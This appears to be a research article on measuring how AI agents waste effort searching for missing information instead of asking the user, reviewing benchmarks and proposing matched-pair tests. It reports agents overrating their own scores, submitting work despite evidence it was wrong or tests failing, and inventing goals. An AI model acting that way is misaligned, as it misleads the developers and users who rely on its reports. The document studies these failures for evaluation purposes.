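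Their results on quality come from earlier tests in which agents had to rebuild programs without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores on hidden tests by 20 percentage points on average, and their ratings had little to do with how well they did on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. But Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. These ratings are predicted scores, not probabilities, so a tester who wants to compute a Brier score would have to ask the agent for its chance of passing a fixed mark instead.

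A long forecast could make a fruitless search seem normal, since an agent that expects to need fifteen minutes has little reason to worry after five. But *BAGEN* (2026) asked agents at each step for upper and lower bounds on the budget they would still need, and found that frontier models were consistently too optimistic. They kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed instead of warning the user. A tester should therefore ask about time, remaining effort and success separately.

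### Asking whether the information is there

None of these estimates is an availability estimate. A success estimate can't replace one, because the agent may expect to succeed by guessing or asking. Request uncertainty can't replace one either. The timeout request is equally incomplete whether or not the operations notes contain the value, so an accurate agent would report the same request uncertainty in both cases.

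Some recent work comes close. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses nearly the same model of search as the stopping rule, including a probability that the records contain the answer. But it assumes the agent knows or has an estimate of this probability, and leaves the case where it doesn't to future research. *SeekerGym* (2026) asks agents what share of the relevant passages they have found so far, which assumes there are passages to find. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) estimates whether the evidence collected so far is enough for a correct answer, not whether more searching would help.

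*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) sorts gaps by category, so that the agent looks up facts, such as order numbers, and asks the user about preferences, such as colours. This rule can go wrong with a concrete fact like the timeout, which the agent would try to look up even though nobody wrote it down.

Matched pairs are a good way to measure the missing estimate, because the tester decides whether the information is there and so knows the right answer. There is a precedent for such pairs in AgentAbstain, which, according to *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), consists of 263 pairs of tasks in which an agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. For the timeout task, the tester could pause the run every few steps, copy the session and ask the copy:

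1. What information do you still need that you haven't found?
2. What is the probability that this information is recorded somewhere your tools can reach?
3. If you keep searching, what is the probability that you will find it within the next ten steps?
4. If you never ask anyone, what is the probability that you will complete the task correctly?

The first question shows whether the agent has noticed the gap. If the agent doesn't mention the timeout, the tester can ask about it by name, but should record that the agent needed the hint. The second gives the availability estimate and, together with the third, shows how quickly the agent expects to succeed. An agent that answers 60% and 39% is acting as if each step has about a 10% chance of finding the value when it is there, because 0.6 × (1 − 0.9^10) = 0.39. The fourth gives a success estimate that doesn't depend on help.

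Before the agent opens the notes, the two versions look identical, so even an accurate agent will give the same first estimate for both and have an AUROC of 0.5 on those estimates. A first estimate of 90% is not necessarily overconfident, because the tester chose to leave the value out of half the versions, while in ordinary projects somebody may have written it down nine times out of ten. The tester can tell the agent that half the versions lack the value, or judge the agent mainly by how its estimate changes.

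Estimates taken later in the search are more informative. Suppose there are 100 pairs and each step has a 10% chance of finding the value if it is there. After ten steps, about 65 of the 100 agents that could find the value will have found it. The other 35 are still searching, along with all 100 that can't find it, so the value is available in only 35 of the 135 remaining runs, or 26%. If the agents knew they had started with even odds, their estimates should now average about 26%. An average of 80% would be strong evidence of overconfidence about the search. The tester should leave out agents that have already found the value, because their certainty would make discrimination look better than it is.

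Some agents will also stop early to ask or guess, and those that continue may be the most optimistic. To compare models fairly, the tester can give each the same prepared search history and ask for an estimate at the same point. *SeekerGym* does this for its own question, so that how well the models search doesn't affect their estimates.

In another variant, based on the instruction to look for bugs, the agent could list reasons why the value might not be written down before giving its estimate. For example, the team might have agreed on it in a call. If the estimates then fell equally in the versions with and without the value, the list would have made the agent more cautious without helping it decide when to ask. If they fell more in the version without the value, that would mean the agent had learned something from its failed searches that its first answer left out.

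## Measuring how much work the search wastes

A log alone isn't enough to measure wasted work, because it depends on what an agent with accurate beliefs would have done. In the stopping-rule example with a 60% chance that the value can be found, the right time to ask was after 4 failed searches if one question counted as much as 20 searches, and after 32 if it counted as much as 200. An 80-step search therefore wastes 76 steps in the first case and 48 in the second, although the logs look the same.

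Testers rarely know these probabilities, so they need simpler measures they can compute from a log. Each of these measures makes some bad runs look good.

### What to count

Studies define a step differently. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) counts every thought, action and result separately, whereas the work it builds on treats a sequence of all three as one iteration. Eighty searches could count as 240 steps or as 80. The most useful unit for measuring a search is a tool call that looks for information, such as opening a file or running a query. The tester should count these calls separately from edits, tests and questions, and record what each one returned.

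The table shows three measures for constructed runs of the timeout task. Every run includes the same three steps to make and test the change, and there are no other steps when the request states 12 seconds.

| Run | Extra steps compared with the complete version | Searches before the first relevant question | Searches after the last new information | Writes 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks after 4 searches | 5 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
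| Guesses immediately | 0 | Never asks | 0 | No |
| Guesses after 80 searches | 80 | Never asks | 76 | No |
| Asks after 80 searches | 81 | 80 | 76 | Yes |

### Extra work and tokens per success

Extra work is the average number of steps or tokens an agent uses on the incomplete version of a task, minus the average on the complete version, for the same model in the same harness. The subtraction removes the work the task needs anyway. But an agent can score well on this measure by giving up early. In the table, the agent that guesses immediately does no extra work.

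Huang and colleagues found the same problem when they removed the goal from requests. Median use fell from 74,300 tokens per run to 58,400, but 99% of the runs below that lower median didn't complete the task. The 90th percentile rose from 195,200 to 288,900 tokens. An average mixes the short failures with the long searches, so a tester should report the spread and group the runs by how they ended, for example with a question, a silent guess or a timeout.

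Extra work also includes useful searches. Gulati and colleagues used a narrower measure in their experiment on supplying missing information partway through a task. They counted an action as wasted if it came before the information arrived and didn't appear in the run with complete instructions. Waste grew the longer they withheld the information. They treat the result as an upper bound, because some of these actions, such as looking up how a database is organised, may still have helped.

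Tokens per success is the total number of tokens in all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of successful runs. It corrects for agents that look efficient because they give up, since their failures add tokens without adding successes. However, it doesn't count the harm from wrong answers. An agent that uses 100,000 tokens per run and succeeds half the time needs 200,000 tokens per success. An agent that uses 20,000 tokens per run and succeeds a tenth of the time also needs 200,000, but it leaves the developer with far more wrong answers to find. The measure also rises when an agent fails for reasons unrelated to searching.

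### When the agent asks and when it stops learning

Ask-F1 doesn't measure when a question comes, so a tester should also count the searches before the first relevant question. The main difficulty is handling runs that never contain one. Suppose an agent asks after 4, 6 and 8 searches in three runs out of ten, and never asks in the other seven. The average of 6 looks excellent only because it leaves out most of the runs. A better measure is the share of all runs in which the agent has asked by the fifth, tenth, twentieth and fortieth search.

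Gulati and colleagues recorded when agents asked questions in 300 sessions of simulated office work, where they could ask at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Agents with the same average timing can do very different amounts of work before asking, because step 4 of 8 and step 40 of 80 both count as halfway.

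An agent that asks before it opens any file scores zero searches, even if the question was unnecessary because the operations notes contain the answer. The tester can catch this by also running the version of the matched pair in which the value can be found.

To count the searches after the last new relevant fact appears, the tester first lists every fact that bears on the missing value. For the timeout, these are the four candidate values and the lack of any agreement in the operations notes. The tester then finds the first tool output that reveals each fact, and counts the searches from the last of these outputs until the agent asks, answers or stops. In the eighty-step search, all the listed facts have appeared by step 4, which leaves 76 searches.

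A single late discovery can distort this number. If the agent found a fifth candidate at step 79, the count would fall from 76 to 1, even though the 74 searches in between had found nothing. Also reporting the longest run of fruitless searches would reveal the problem. The measure also relies on hindsight, because after step 4 the agent couldn't know that nothing else would turn up.

A matched pair of tasks, one with the value in the notes and one without it, offers a fairer standard. If the agent finds the value within 12 searches in 95% of the runs where the notes contain it, then searches beyond the twelfth probably had little chance of success in the runs where they don't. This holds only if the tester put the value where a real team would.

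### Judging individual searches

Some researchers judge each call in the log. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 221 runs in which two sizes of the model Qwen3.5 worked on GAIA, a set of long research tasks that require tools. By its criteria, 68% of calls were removable, meaning that the agent could have dropped them or merged them with a neighbouring call without losing the evidence for its answer. The share of runs with at least one removable call was similar for both models, at 86% for the smaller and 80% for the larger.

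The problems fall into three kinds. Calls that bring no new information are the most common and do the least harm. Repeated calls are worse, because an agent can loop until it reaches its limit without answering. In the third kind, a search turns up a helpful clue but the agent doesn't follow it up, which is also strongly associated with wrong answers.

The 68% figure probably overstates how much work a well-informed agent would have avoided. A call that finds nothing adds no evidence to the final answer, so it counts as removable even if the agent searched a sensible place, such as the operations notes in the timeout task.

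Repeated calls are easier to identify from a log, though not all of them are wasteful. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026) defines a duplicate step as a call very similar to an earlier one, made when nothing important has changed. It doesn't count rerun tests, commands whose output changes over time, or deliberate batches of similar operations.

Counts of wasteful steps can also make good runs look bad. *AgentLens* (2026) compared successful and failed coding runs and found redundant steps in 51% of the successful ones and 48% of the failed ones. It attributes this to the best successful runs being longer and more thorough. Including files outside the known solutions was a better sign of failure, and failed runs were 58% more likely to do it.

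Ye and colleagues also propose a correction for agents that save work by skipping necessary searches:

cost = (calls + repeated calls) / budget + (1 − share of needed evidence found)

The budget is an estimate of how many calls the task requires. Suppose the timeout task has a budget of five calls, enough for four searches and a question, and the only evidence that counts is the developer's answer. An agent that makes those five calls scores 5/5 + 0 = 1, where lower is better. One that guesses immediately also scores 0/5 + 1 = 1, and one that makes 80 different searches and then guesses scores 80/5 + 1 = 17. The immediate guess no longer scores better than the five-call run, but it doesn't score worse either, so the tester still has to check the answer. Rewarding efficiency without such a correction can backfire. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with a more conventional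 efficiency reward drifted towards making no tool calls at all.

### What missing information costs in AM-Bench

AM-Bench gives the broadest comparison of token use with complete and incomplete instructions. For each of its 48 tasks, Huang and colleagues compared a complete version with six versions that blur or remove the goal, the context or the constraints. The context covers which inputs, sources and tools to use, and the constraints limit what the agent may access or change. They ran each version three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

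The table's figures for tokens per success are calculated from the two columns before them and do not appear in the paper. They are approximate because the token averages leave out runs with no recorded tokens. The last column is the estimated increase in the success rate, in percentage points, if every agent that asked had received complete information.

| Version | Success | Average tokens | Tokens per success (arithmetic) | Runs with a question | Estimated gain from answers |
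|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | 106,900 | 140,000 | not reported | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 126,700 | 507,000 | 13.2% | 6.6 |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 119,500 | 956,000 | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 181,100 | 651,000 | 11.7% | 6.6 |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 166,000 | 856,000 | 15.6% | 9.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 33.7% | 125,900 | 374,000 | 5.8% | 3.1 |
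| Constraints missing | 0.0% | 138,100 | no successes | 4.9% | 3.2 |

With ambiguous context, agents used 4.7 times as many tokens per success as with complete instructions. Most of this increase came from more frequent failure rather than longer runs. Tokens per run rose by a factor of 1.7, while the success rate fell by a factor of 2.8. When context was missing, tokens per run rose by a factor of 1.6 and the success rate fell by a factor of 3.9. Using tokens per success to measure how much longer the agents searched would therefore greatly overstate the increase.

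The runs did get longer with ambiguous context, though. The average number of turns rose 39%, from 7.2 to 10.0, while tokens rose 69%. The larger rise in tokens is consistent with the harness resending the history to the model at every step. A few very long runs also pulled up the average token count; the median rose by 35,500 tokens, about half as much as the average.

Huang and colleagues call finding and comparing possible data sources "one plausible source" of the extra tokens, but they didn't measure how many tokens agents spent on it. They looked more closely at GLM-5.3 running in Codex. With ambiguous context, it called tools that offered the wrong source or object in 75% of runs, compared with 1% when the instructions were complete. The researchers had added these tools as distractors, so the amount of extra searching partly reflects the test's design. About half of the runs with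 such calls still completed the task.

Some of this searching may have been the right choice. In the complete version of one sales report task, the agent is told which source is authoritative. In the ambiguous version, it is told to work this out from the available sources, so an agent that opens several of them is following its instructions. Even the version with missing context includes a tool whose name shows that it reads the primary data. AM-Bench doesn't separate information that agents could find from information they couldn't, so the extra tokens they use don't measure wasted work.

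The 300-second time limit hides the longest searches. At 15 seconds per step, a run ends after 20 steps, so an 80-step search can't occur. With ambiguous context, 9.5% of runs hit the limit, compared with 3.9% with complete instructions. The limit also affects some models far more than others. Across the incomplete versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of time with the task unfinished in 17.5% of runs, compared with 0.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

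Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that asked a good question and waited was counted as having failed. When GLM-5.3 ran in Codex without a goal, 112 runs ended with the task unfinished but no rules broken, and the agent had asked for information in 55 of them. Tokens per success does not distinguish these runs from ones where the agent gave up.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of every run containing a question with the same agent's average on the complete version. This raised the success rate from 27.8% to 34.4% with ambiguous context and from 19.4% to 29.1% with missing context. The gains are small mainly because few agents asked. By the same estimate, their questions covered only 13% of the failures that complete information could have prevented when context was ambiguous, and 17% when it was missing.

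The estimate assumes that an answer supplies all the missing information and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. It also leaves out the tokens an agent uses before it asks. Replacing the token counts in the same way lowers the average by 7,700 tokens with ambiguous context and by 600 with missing context, but these figures don't measure how much work an earlier question would save.

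The finding that asking varied more between harnesses than between models also depends heavily on one harness, NullClaw. On incomplete tasks, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and in 8.5–10.7% of runs in the other three harnesses. Without NullClaw, asking varied more between models than between harnesses.

### Searching for answers that don't exist

Searches for something that can't be found are easier to study with short questions than with long tasks. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) pairs three kinds of unanswerable questions with similar answerable ones. Some concern things nobody knows yet, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others contain a false assumption, such as how many eggs tigers lay. The rest are unclear, such as what the capital of Georgia is, since Georgia could be the country or the American state. The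 paper gives the total as 1,188 questions, although its three categories add up to 1,158.

A model was marked correct on an unanswerable question if it declined to give a definite answer, for example by asking for clarification. Only the unclear questions resemble the timeout task, because the user could say which Georgia they meant, but nobody can say who will win a future World Cup.

The study's main measure of cost is Tokens Per Correctness (TPC):

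TPC = total of (generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches) / number of correct responses

For example, a response with 400 generated tokens, 8,000 input tokens and three searches has a weighted total of 400 + 2,000 + 1,500 = 3,900. If half of such responses are correct, TPC is 7,800. The weights are supposed to reflect market prices, but the weight for searches looks like a mistake. At the paper's prices of $0.60 per million output tokens and $5 per thousand searches, one search is worth about 8,300 output tokens, not 500, so TPC understates the price of searching.

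Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without a search tool that allowed up to ten searches per question. With the tool, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but models correctly held back on only 47.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 54.7%. The paper reports these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative; the differences are 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points. TPC doubled from 382 to 765. Models did worst on the unclear questions, correctly holding back on only 28% without search and 22% with it.

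More searching soon stopped helping. When o4-mini's limit rose from 3 searches to 19, overall accuracy slipped from 60.9% to 60.1%, while TPC rose from 4,661 to 9,120. In the main results, the same model had a TPC of only 1,020 with up to ten searches, so the trend is more informative than the exact figures. Poor sources also raised TPC, which across six models was 3.6 times as high with a noisy collection of web pages as with a current copy of Wikipedia.

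One likely reason is that documents rarely state that a question has no known answer. Only 13–22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions suggested there was no answer, and models declined to answer far more often when they saw only documents of this kind. Similarly, a code repository might contain four timeouts but no note that the team never wrote down the one it agreed on.

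Xie and colleagues measured waste more directly. They took correct responses and removed the searches one at a time, starting with the last. After each removal, the model had to respond using only the searches that remained. They counted the smallest number of searches that still led to a correct response as the number the model needed. Six models made 0.62 searches per question on average but needed only 0.36, an excess of about 70%, or roughly one unnecessary search for every four questions.

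This method leaves out every wrong response, even though answering an unanswerable question used more resources than any other outcome for most models. It also counts a search as unnecessary if it only confirmed a correct guess, even though the model had no way to verify the guess beforehand.

A tester could adapt the method to long tasks by copying the session at several points and requiring each copy to ask a question instead of searching further. The earliest copy that asks which timeout the operations team chose would show when the agent knew enough to ask. Searches after that point could still have found the answer, so this should be only one of several measures.

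### Searching when nothing is missing

Some agents search even when they have everything they need. *What 50,000 Runs of a 5-Line Eval Taught Us* (2026) describes a test that the team behind VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, runs before each of its larger benchmarks. The agent starts in an empty folder and receives the instruction "Add HELLO to HELLO.txt." The harness includes the folder's state in the prompt, so the agent needs only one call to create the file. Over six months, the team collected 50,974 runs from 30 models.

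All the models passed most of the time, but they did very different amounts of work. One model created the file directly in every successful run, while five never did. Another listed the contents of the empty folder in 96% of its runs, and a third both listed the contents and searched for files in 56%. About 50 output tokens are enough for the task, but the models averaged from 55 to 3,676. Larger models weren't always more wasteful. One averaged 160 tokens, compared with 485 for a smaller model from the same family.

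These searches seem to come from a habit of exploring before acting, though a model might also be checking that the description of the folder is accurate. They can't come from overestimating the chance of finding missing information, because no information was missing. Exploring first can help on longer tasks, as the VS Code team points out. A single very simple task also can't show how an agent behaves on a real project. The published results don't include the models' names, so a tester can't look up how a particular model behaves.

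In the timeout task, an agent with this habit might list ten folders even when the request gives the timeout as 12 seconds. Subtracting its searches on this complete version from its searches on the incomplete one would remove these ten from the count. The subtraction works less well if the habit depends on the request, for instance if the agent explores more whenever the wording is vague. Some of the remaining searches would then still come from habit, even though they appear only when information is missing.

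## Telling overconfidence from other causes of long searches

Counting an agent's wasted searches doesn't explain them. Suppose an agent has searched sixty times for the agreed timeout, found nothing new and still hasn't asked the developer. At least five explanations fit this log:

1. The agent overestimated its chance of finding the value from the start.
2. It hasn't lowered its estimate enough as its searches failed.
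3. It recognises that it is stuck but doesn't act on this.
4. It treats asking as costly or forbidden.
5. Its training rewarded only finishing tasks alone, so it rarely stops to ask.

Only explanations 1 and 2 involve overconfidence about the search. Under the others, the agent might correctly estimate at step sixty that it has almost no chance of finding the value and still search again.

A tester can tell explanations 1 and 2 apart by collecting several availability estimates during the run. Suppose each search has a 10% chance of finding the value if it is there. An agent that starts at 95% should then fall to 45% after thirty failed searches and 3% after sixty, according to the formula behind the stopping rule. An agent that starts too optimistic but learns normally will follow this path, while one that doesn't learn from its failures will still be near 95%.

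A slow decline in confidence can be correct. An agent that expects each search to succeed only 2% of the time should still be 85% confident after sixty failures. It can be distinguished from an agent that is stuck at 95% and expects 10% per search by its estimated chance of success in the next ten searches, which should be about 16% rather than 62%.

The explanations can also combine. If the files always contained the answer in an agent's training tasks, the agent may have learned to expect this everywhere, in which case its training would have caused its overconfidence.

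### What the failed runs on HiL-Bench show

Trinh and colleagues analysed more than 3,600 failed runs on HiL-Bench. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, sorted the failures into three areas:

- **Tool use:** the agent didn't call the right tool, or called it with the wrong details.
- **Alignment:** the agent pursued the wrong aim or made something up.
- **Logic:** the agent reasoned wrongly from correct information.

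It then recorded how the agent failed in each area. The table shows the three results most relevant to long searches, all from database tasks in which the agents had nobody to ask. Each percentage is a share of the model's failures in that area, with the number of failures in brackets.

| Model | Logic: applied a wrong belief | Alignment: submitted despite evidence that the result was wrong | Tool use: never made the decisive call |
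|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 89% (96) | 20% (25) | 5% (19) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 76% (99) | 20% (15) | 7% (14) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% (99) | 18% (22) | 56% (50) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% (97) | 45% (20) | 83% (40) |

The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to stand for "stable economic conditions", although according to the business information the database had no such column. In another, the request was about mentorship badges, but the model searched for badges of any kind.

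Trinh and colleagues describe this pattern as overconfidence, but their category of wrong beliefs also includes ordinary programming mistakes, such as misunderstanding how a database command works. A tester could separate the two by also classifying failures on versions of the same tasks with no information missing. Mistakes that are just as common on those versions are not caused by the missing information.

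The 45% figure for Claude is the best-known evidence that an agent can recognise that it is stuck and carry on anyway. It represents 9 of 20 alignment failures, so the margin of error is wide, from about 26% to 66%. Those 9 are about 6% of the 157 failures the judge recorded for Claude in this condition across all three areas. The agent also had nobody to ask, so it may have seen no way to end the run except to submit a poor answer.

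The runs in which agents could ask are therefore more informative. In these, Claude submitted despite such evidence in 8 of 20 alignment failures (40%), compared with 12 of 34 for GPT-5.3-Codex (35%), 11 of 35 for Gemini (31%) and 6 of 21 for GPT-5.4 Pro (29%), so the gap between Claude and the other models almost disappeared. Claude was still the only model that explicitly reported that a database task was impossible. No model did this on programming tasks, although all of them sometimes submitted work after seeing tests fail.

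These results depend on a language model's judgment. When Claude Sonnet 4 classified the same runs again, its agreement with itself was 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so its labels were consistent, though they could still be wrong. The researchers also checked random samples by hand and revised the definitions until they saw no systematic disagreements. But the judge can only tell that an agent knows it is stuck if the agent says so in writing, so a model that shows less of its reasoning may seem less aware of its problems.

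The models that looked most overconfident also had the shortest runs, while Claude, which expressed doubt most openly, had the longest. If overconfidence were the main cause of long searches, the opposite would be more likely. But the models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't rule out that overconfidence lengthens searches within a single model.

An agent that is overconfident about what it already knows may well search less. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failures on simulated household tasks and 30 on tasks involving everyday apps. In 8 of the household failures and 11 of the app failures, the agent acted before it had the information it needed. Some agents found the relevant note or document but assumed they knew its format instead of opening it. In the timeout example, an overconfident agent would write 30 seconds without looking at the operations notes.

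Some runs may also have been longer because the agent had nobody to ask. When Gemini couldn't ask questions, it never made the decisive call in 28 of its 50 tool-use failures on database tasks. When it could ask, this happened in 3 of 17, though most of the calls it then made were wrong. Claude's share of failures without the decisive call fell much less, so having nobody to ask explains little of its behaviour.

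### Noticing a gap and carrying on

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what these models do when a maths problem lacks information needed to solve it. They took problems with two or three numerical conditions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. They removed one condition at random from each problem and had people discard the versions that were still solvable. This left 582 problems, each paired with its original.

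A model counted as abstaining if it pointed out the missing condition and either asked for it or declined to answer. The table shows some of the results. Response length is in tokens and includes the chain of thought.

| Model | Length on complete problems | Length on incomplete problems | Abstained on incomplete problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
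| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| **Other models** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 wrote 2.6 times as much on the incomplete problems, yet rarely abstained. The extra text was repetitive, with words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" appearing about 45 times per response, compared with 4 on complete problems. The model did even worse on formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?", where it used 4,757 tokens on average and abstained only 6% of the time.

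DeepSeek-R1 often expressed doubts early about whether a problem was solvable. GPT-4o checked each step for such doubts and found them in 95.5% of R1's responses to the incomplete GSM8K problems. On average, the first doubt came at step 2, while the responses ran to 54 steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can detect missing information but don't dare to act on it, which is explanation 3.

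Explanation 2 fits these results too. A model that only suspects a problem is unsolvable, say with 30% probability, has good reason to check again, especially if nearly all the problems it has seen before had answers. Its mistake would be to remain at 30% after forty fruitless steps. Fan and colleagues didn't ask the models for probabilities, so they can't tell whether R1 still expected to find a solution at step 40. A tester should also count how often the model voices the same doubt about solvable problems, since a model that doubts everything would voice it often about both kinds.

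These are older models, and they had no tools or files to search. A three-line maths problem is also short enough to read in full and see that a number is missing. An agent looking for the timeout can open another file, so it has a better reason to continue.

Newer research finds a similar gap between noticing that information is missing and acting on it, but a weaker effect on length. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to abstain in that case and stop reasoning as soon as possible. The models still did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, even though they needed no more than about the first quarter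 of their reasoning to identify what was missing.

The models' reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, but the researchers put the probability that it was longer at only 85%. They also tested 83 people, who spent about the same time on both kinds of question. The prompt explicitly allowed the models to abstain, so they are unlikely to have failed because they believed abstaining was forbidden. This is some evidence against explanation 4, although declining to answer a question is different from interrupting a colleague.

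In some models, failing to notice missing information is a bigger problem than noticing it and answering anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on problems that lacked a premise. After training, it abstained on 63.6% of incomplete questions, up from 21.1%, and its reasoning showed it had detected the gap in 77.8% of cases. Assuming it abstained only when it had detected a gap, it noticed the gap but answered anyway in about 14% of cases and never noticed it in about 22%.

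An agent that doesn't notice a gap may have replaced the request with a different one. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes this as a general explanation of why models answer when they should abstain. In examples from *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 received problems with no stated goal, invented a goal in its first paragraph and then solved the resulting problem. In the timeout task, an agent might read "the value operations agreed on" as "a sensible value for production". It would then search for one, find 30 seconds and stop, with no sign of doubt in its log. The first question in the matched-pair test, which asks the agent what information it still needs, would reveal the substitution.

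### Instructions that discourage asking

An agent may search for a long time because its instructions tell it to. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* includes a prompt, for developers who want the model to work more independently, that says "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty" and tells the model to research or deduce the most reasonable approach instead. An agent with this prompt that searches eighty times for the timeout and then writes 30 is following its instructions, so the long search doesn't show whether it overestimated its chances of finding the value.

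The guide also describes how a demand for thoroughness can lengthen searches. The prompt for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, told the model to be thorough and get the full picture before replying. This had worked well with older models, but GPT-5 often searched repeatedly on small tasks it could have done from its own knowledge. After Cursor's developers softened the wording, the model made better decisions about when to search. The guide gives no figures, but the wording changed how much the model searched even though it did not concern how likely a search was to succeed.

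More recent guides are less absolute. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* suggests telling the model to "prefer making progress over stopping for clarification", but only when the request is clear enough to attempt. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* notes that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For developers who don't want this, it offers a prompt that limits clarifying questions to cases such as when the model is "concretely blocked" or the user has to make a decision. Another of its prompts tells the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them.

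These two prompts could lead to different results on the timeout task. Under the first, the agent should ask, because only operations can supply the value. Under the second, it could write 30 seconds and flag it as an assumption, since a timeout is easy to change back. A tester who counted the flagged guess as a failure to ask would penalise the agent for following its instructions.

An agent may also believe that nobody is there to answer. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco describes asking Claude Code why it kept going in directions he hadn't approved. The agent showed him a passage that he says is part of its standing instructions. According to this passage, the user "is not watching in real time and cannot answer questions mid-task". If an agent has been told this, searching for longer is reasonable because its only alternatives are to guess or give up.

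The passage comes from one user's report, and Claude Code's instructions change quickly. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than 80% of these instructions for its more advanced models. Testers should therefore save the full instructions with every run rather than rely on published copies.

Agents seem to respond to what users say about approval. On *PersonaCUABench* tasks that required an action, agents asked a question in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the action first, but in only 16% when the user told them to act. Most of the questions in the first group were requests for confirmation, so the result doesn't show that permission makes agents ask about missing information. Pu and colleagues' comparison of busy and available users comes closer to showing this.

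The differences between harnesses that Huang and colleagues found are also consistent with explanation 4, because a harness supplies part of the agent's instructions. But harnesses also differ in their tools and in how they manage the conversation. To isolate the effect of the instructions, a tester would have to change only the harness's sentences about asking.

### Training with nobody to ask

Suppose that in training an agent scores 1 if its final change passes the tests and 0 otherwise. Searching isn't penalized, and nobody answers questions, so an agent that stops to ask scores 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, and one more search before guessing can only help. The best strategy is to search until the steps run out and then guess, even if the chance of finding anything is one in a thousand. Training like this could produce long searches even in an agent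 that estimates perfectly accurately whether the information is available.

There is some indirect evidence that training has this kind of effect. Fan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models overthink because their training rewards correct answers without limiting length enough. They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. It then wrote longer responses to school maths problems and abstained less often. This shows that a model can easily learn this behaviour by imitation, but it doesn't explain why R1 had it.

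Tsvilodub and colleagues compared reasoning models with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions without long reasoning. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the other versions were better at abstaining. The researchers attribute this difference to the reasoning training. However, the two versions of a model can also differ in other parts of their training, and the researchers had to compare one DeepSeek model with a Llama model. The effect also isn't universal, since o1 abstained on incomplete GSM8K problems more often than any of the five models without reasoning training in Fan and colleagues' tests.

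*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* suggests that learning to think at length conflicts with learning to ask for information. In its examples, DeepSeek-R1 identified a problem as incomplete but tried to fill the gap itself, even when the prompt explicitly gave it the option to ask.

None of these studies compared an agent trained with tools where it could ask questions with one trained where it couldn't. Trinh and colleagues found that rewarding good questions in training can make a model ask more, but this doesn't show that the lack of such a reward caused the problem.

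### An experiment to separate the explanations

The best experiment would combine matched pairs with different instructions about asking, and collect the agent's availability estimates during the search. Some existing tests have part of this design. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, distinguishes between details the agent can work out from the user's history and details only the user knows. By default, the best agent asked about 44.3% of the details that only the user knew. A low rate like this fits all five explanations unless the tester also knows what the agent expected to find.

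For the timeout task, the tester could proceed as follows:

1. Build matched pairs, with the same number of irrelevant files in both versions.
2. Tell the agent that each search costs 1 point and a wrong value costs 1,000, so that a poor guess is never worthwhile.
3. Assign each run at random to one of four instructions: asking is allowed and costs 40 points, asking is allowed and costs 200 points, asking is forbidden, or no mention of asking.
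4. Copy the session every ten searches and ask the copy for its availability estimate.
5. Record every search and question, and how the run ends.

Irrelevant files alone can lengthen a search. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), agents had to decide whether to act when a supporting record was missing. Adding irrelevant records led them to make 1.0 to 1.2 more calls for information per run, without clearly changing how often they acted.

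The tester also has to record what the agent does after its first reaction. *AgentHabit* classifies an agent by its first response to the first important gap, so an agent that made an assumption at step 5 and asked about it at step 40 would count as not having asked.

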